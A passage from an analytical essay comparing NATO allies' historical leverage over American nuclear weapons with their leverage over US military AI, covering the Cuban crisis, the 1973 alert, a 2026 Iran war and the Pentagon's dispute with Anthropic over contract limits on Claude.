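In a paper for a NATO defence ministers' meeting in 1958, American officials wrote that it was "imperative not to weaken the deterrent" by making it appear that the Council or any single member could veto the use of force or of atomic weapons. If a veto seemed possible, the Soviet Union might attack in the hope of frightening one government into using it. By 1954 the United States had security treaties with more than 20 countries, and if it had given all of them a veto, its promise to protect any of them would not have been credible.

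Betts describes a trade-off between positive control, the assurance that a weapon will fire when its owner decides to use it, and negative control, the ability to prevent it from firing. Each additional government that has to agree makes both unwanted and wanted launches less likely.

This is a strong argument against giving fifteen governments a veto over all of NATO's weapons, but a much weaker one against a host's veto over the weapons on its own soil. Britain's key could stop 60 Thor missiles but had no effect on the American bombers and submarines based elsewhere, so the chance that a British officer might refuse to turn it could not have made Soviet planners feel safe. The 1958 paper treated both kinds of veto as the same danger, which suited a government that opposed both.

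Many allies did not want a veto. West German officials feared delay, and some Danish officials feared the responsibility. A German veto would also have encouraged countries with much less to lose by waiting to demand their own. These attitudes suggest that some hosts got weak promises because they did not press for stronger ones.

For AI, the deterrence argument applies best to autonomous weapons that would defend against an invasion. If Russia knew that one distant ally could switch off most of the drones defending Estonia, it might concentrate on pressuring that ally. Estonia's own veto would do little harm, because Estonia would want the drones to fire. The argument hardly applies to a host country's rules about how carefully people check an AI target list. An enemy is deterred by the aircraft and missiles that might hit it, and checking some targets more slowly would not weaken that deterrence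 much.

### Cuba and the 1973 alert

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. He sent Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, to Paris, where President Charles de Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult or to inform. Acheson admitted he had come to inform, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes consultation in NATO during the crisis as "notable by its absence".

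The Athens Guidelines were five months old when the Cuban missile crisis began, but they covered only the use of nuclear weapons, which President Kennedy did not order. European governments still faced the danger they most feared, that the Soviet Union might answer American action in Cuba by moving against West Berlin. To help end the crisis, Kennedy's brother Robert secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Turkey could block the launch of these missiles under a dual-key arrangement, but it had no say in the bargain to remove them.

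Britain did influence one decision. Washington wanted to put NATO's forces on a higher alert, but Harold Macmillan told General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, that Britain would not agree, because mobilisation had sometimes caused wars. Norstad held back, with Washington's consent. Macmillan's opinion counted because NATO could hardly go on alert in Britain without British cooperation.

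In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. Late on 24 October, a small group of American officials met at the White House without Nixon and put American forces worldwide on higher alert. They told the British ambassador soon after, and most other allies hours later. Several European governments had already refused to let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to resupply Israel, so the transport planes refuelled in the Portuguese Azores. In June 1974 the allies declared in Ottawa that they would strengthen the practice of frank and timely consultation.

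No nuclear weapons were fired in either crisis, so neither tested a promise about firing them. But both show when consultation fails. In each, American leaders believed they were confronting Moscow directly, thought secrecy or speed essential, and did not need an ally's permission for the first step. Allies could still refuse the use of their territory, and in both years some did.

### Why AI gives hosts less leverage

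The United States can run a targeting model on a server in Virginia that no ally can shut down. It can also fly bombers without forward bases, as it did in June 2025, when B-2s flew from Missouri to bomb Iran's nuclear sites and returned home. That trip took about 37 hours, however, and a bomber based in Gloucestershire can make the journey in less than half the time. Washington can do without allied airfields for one raid, but it will want them for weeks of bombing. It will also want allied bases for short-range drones and coastal vessels, which have to start near their targets.

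An ally that supplies data also gains some leverage, though less than one that supplies a runway. Radar stations in Norway or Japan provide coverage that no American sensor provides from the same place, and losing it would matter to Washington. But Maven merges so many feeds that it will usually keep working when one stops.

An ally's threat to build its own AI also puts less pressure on Washington than a threat to build a bomb. France and Germany both have companies that make military AI, and no treaty forbids any ally from developing it. A German atomic bomb would have alarmed Moscow and perhaps started a crisis, whereas a German targeting model would mostly cost an American company some sales. Washington might welcome it as a sign that Europe was paying more for its own defence. Like an independent nuclear force, a national model would protect its owner against being cut off, but would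 not limit how American forces used their own models.

For now, allies depend on the United States for military AI more than it depends on them. NATO itself relies on an American company for Maven. If Washington restricted exports, withheld updates or forced a change of supplier, allies would have to adapt. Frühling and O'Neil found that promises about nuclear cooperation depend on bargaining power. If the same is true of AI, most allies should expect weaker promises.

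Military AI's lack of exceptional status probably matters most. It sorts images, schedules repairs, ranks targets and drafts reports without a president having to authorize its use. Dulles wanted atomic weapons to be an ordinary means of fighting, which commanders could use once they had permission to fight, and military AI already has that status. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because activating them is a distinct act that many governments and voters already regard as different. Allies who want a say over these weapons have reason to defend that distinction, as Churchill did for the bomb, before the weapons become routine.

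### What refusal cost in 2026

When Spain refused to help in the Iran war, President Trump threatened to cut off trade with it. Press reports also described plans to penalise other NATO members that had not helped. During the Cold War, the United States usually responded to a difficult host country by offering a vaguer promise, with the notable exception of New Zealand, which lost its security guarantee.

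The threat to cut off trade with Spain was hard to carry out. Spain trades as part of the European Union's single market, so doing so would mean a dispute with the whole Union. The US Navy also keeps missile-defence destroyers at Rota, one of the bases Spain had barred from use in the war, and would not want to lose that base. A smaller ally outside the Union, with no base that Washington valued, would be much more vulnerable to such a threat.

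Even an unfulfilled threat can affect the next decision. Britain first refused the Americans, then agreed and later widened its terms, while Trump complained. Nobody can separate the effect of that pressure from that of Iranian missiles falling on the Gulf. But a government deciding whether to restrict its ally's AI will remember that a country that refused during the war faced public threats, while ministers in a country that agreed could leave the details vague.

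Retaliation over AI could also be less visible. If a host stopped a data feed, its ally could share less intelligence, delay a software update or limit the access of the host's officers. Voters would not notice these steps, and the host might not be able to prove they were punishments.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how Washington reacted when an outsider set conditions on its forces' use of AI. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to relax these terms, and Anthropic refused. In letters dated 3 March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it had never before applied that label to an American company.

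Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. In August a judge in Northern California found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company on a parallel designation, by two votes to one.

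The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the company's technical control over its product. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation. The majority accepted that this left the department unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". It rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in the majority's view, the department had acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI.

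Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the complaint about reliability. A customer who distrusts a product does not usually need to declare it a security risk, and the law allows such exclusions only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government would reply that its contractors might still build Claude into systems it depends on, and the designation covered those contractors as well.

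On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling stood in the meantime.

The department's argument resembles General Lemnitzer's 1962 objection to locks on nuclear weapons. Soldiers do not want equipment that may fail in battle because someone far away controls it. An ally that proposes a technical veto inside an American system, such as a required signature or an approval step, should expect the same objection. An American court has now accepted a version of it.

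But Washington did not treat all outside conditions this way. Two days before the date on the letters to Anthropic, Britain had limited American bombers at its bases to defensive strikes, and the Americans accepted the limit and sent the bombers. They could still attack other targets from elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's conditions applied wherever American forces used its software. The Pentagon could also replace Claude with other companies' AI more easily than it could find another airfield as convenient as Fairford.

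An ally also has a different standing from a supplier. The department can exclude an American company under procurement law, but not the British government, which belongs to a treaty alliance and controls its own territory. A host government can object that an enemy may bomb its people for what its ally does, and Iran named Fairford as a legitimate target. A developer can argue instead that it may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. The company had one advantage over an ally, since it could ask a judge to overturn its punishment, while Spain could only complain or retaliate.

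The dispute is therefore weak evidence that Washington would reject every condition an ally set on AI. It is better evidence that Washington would reject conditions that apply wherever the software is used and that someone outside the chain of command can enforce. Britain's terms had neither feature, which probably helps explain why Washington accepted them.

### What allies can still use

Voters can help a government resist an ally, because a minister facing a hostile parliament has a believable reason to refuse. Betts notes that on the few occasions when nuclear policy attracted public attention in Europe, officials worried about keeping the deterrent credible while the public was strongly anti-nuclear. The pressure for limits came more from voters than from negotiators. But voters have to know there is something to oppose, and a software change is unlikely to draw protests. An accident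 could change that quickly. If investigators traced a strike like the one on the school in Minab to a host country's airfield or data, its government could not deflect questions by refusing to discuss an ally's operations.

American commanders also want allies to use compatible systems. If German law forbids German pilots from attacking a target that only a machine has identified, a coalition cannot assign such targets to German aircraft. Washington then has a practical reason to record how people checked each target, because otherwise it loses some of the allied force it hoped to use. This gives allies leverage when they plan to fight alongside the United States, as they would in defending the Baltic states. It gave them little in the Iran war, which the United States and Israel started without NATO.

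Legal risk may be the most durable source of leverage. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it, and Germany's constitutional court has held that victims abroad may in some circumstances enforce Germany's duties. Officials who could face a court have a personal reason to ask what their help is for. In late 2025 Britain reportedly stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. Washington disputed the report. An ally can withhold data without a treaty, a key or access to American software. But the strikes continued, so even if the report was right, Britain limited only its own part in them.
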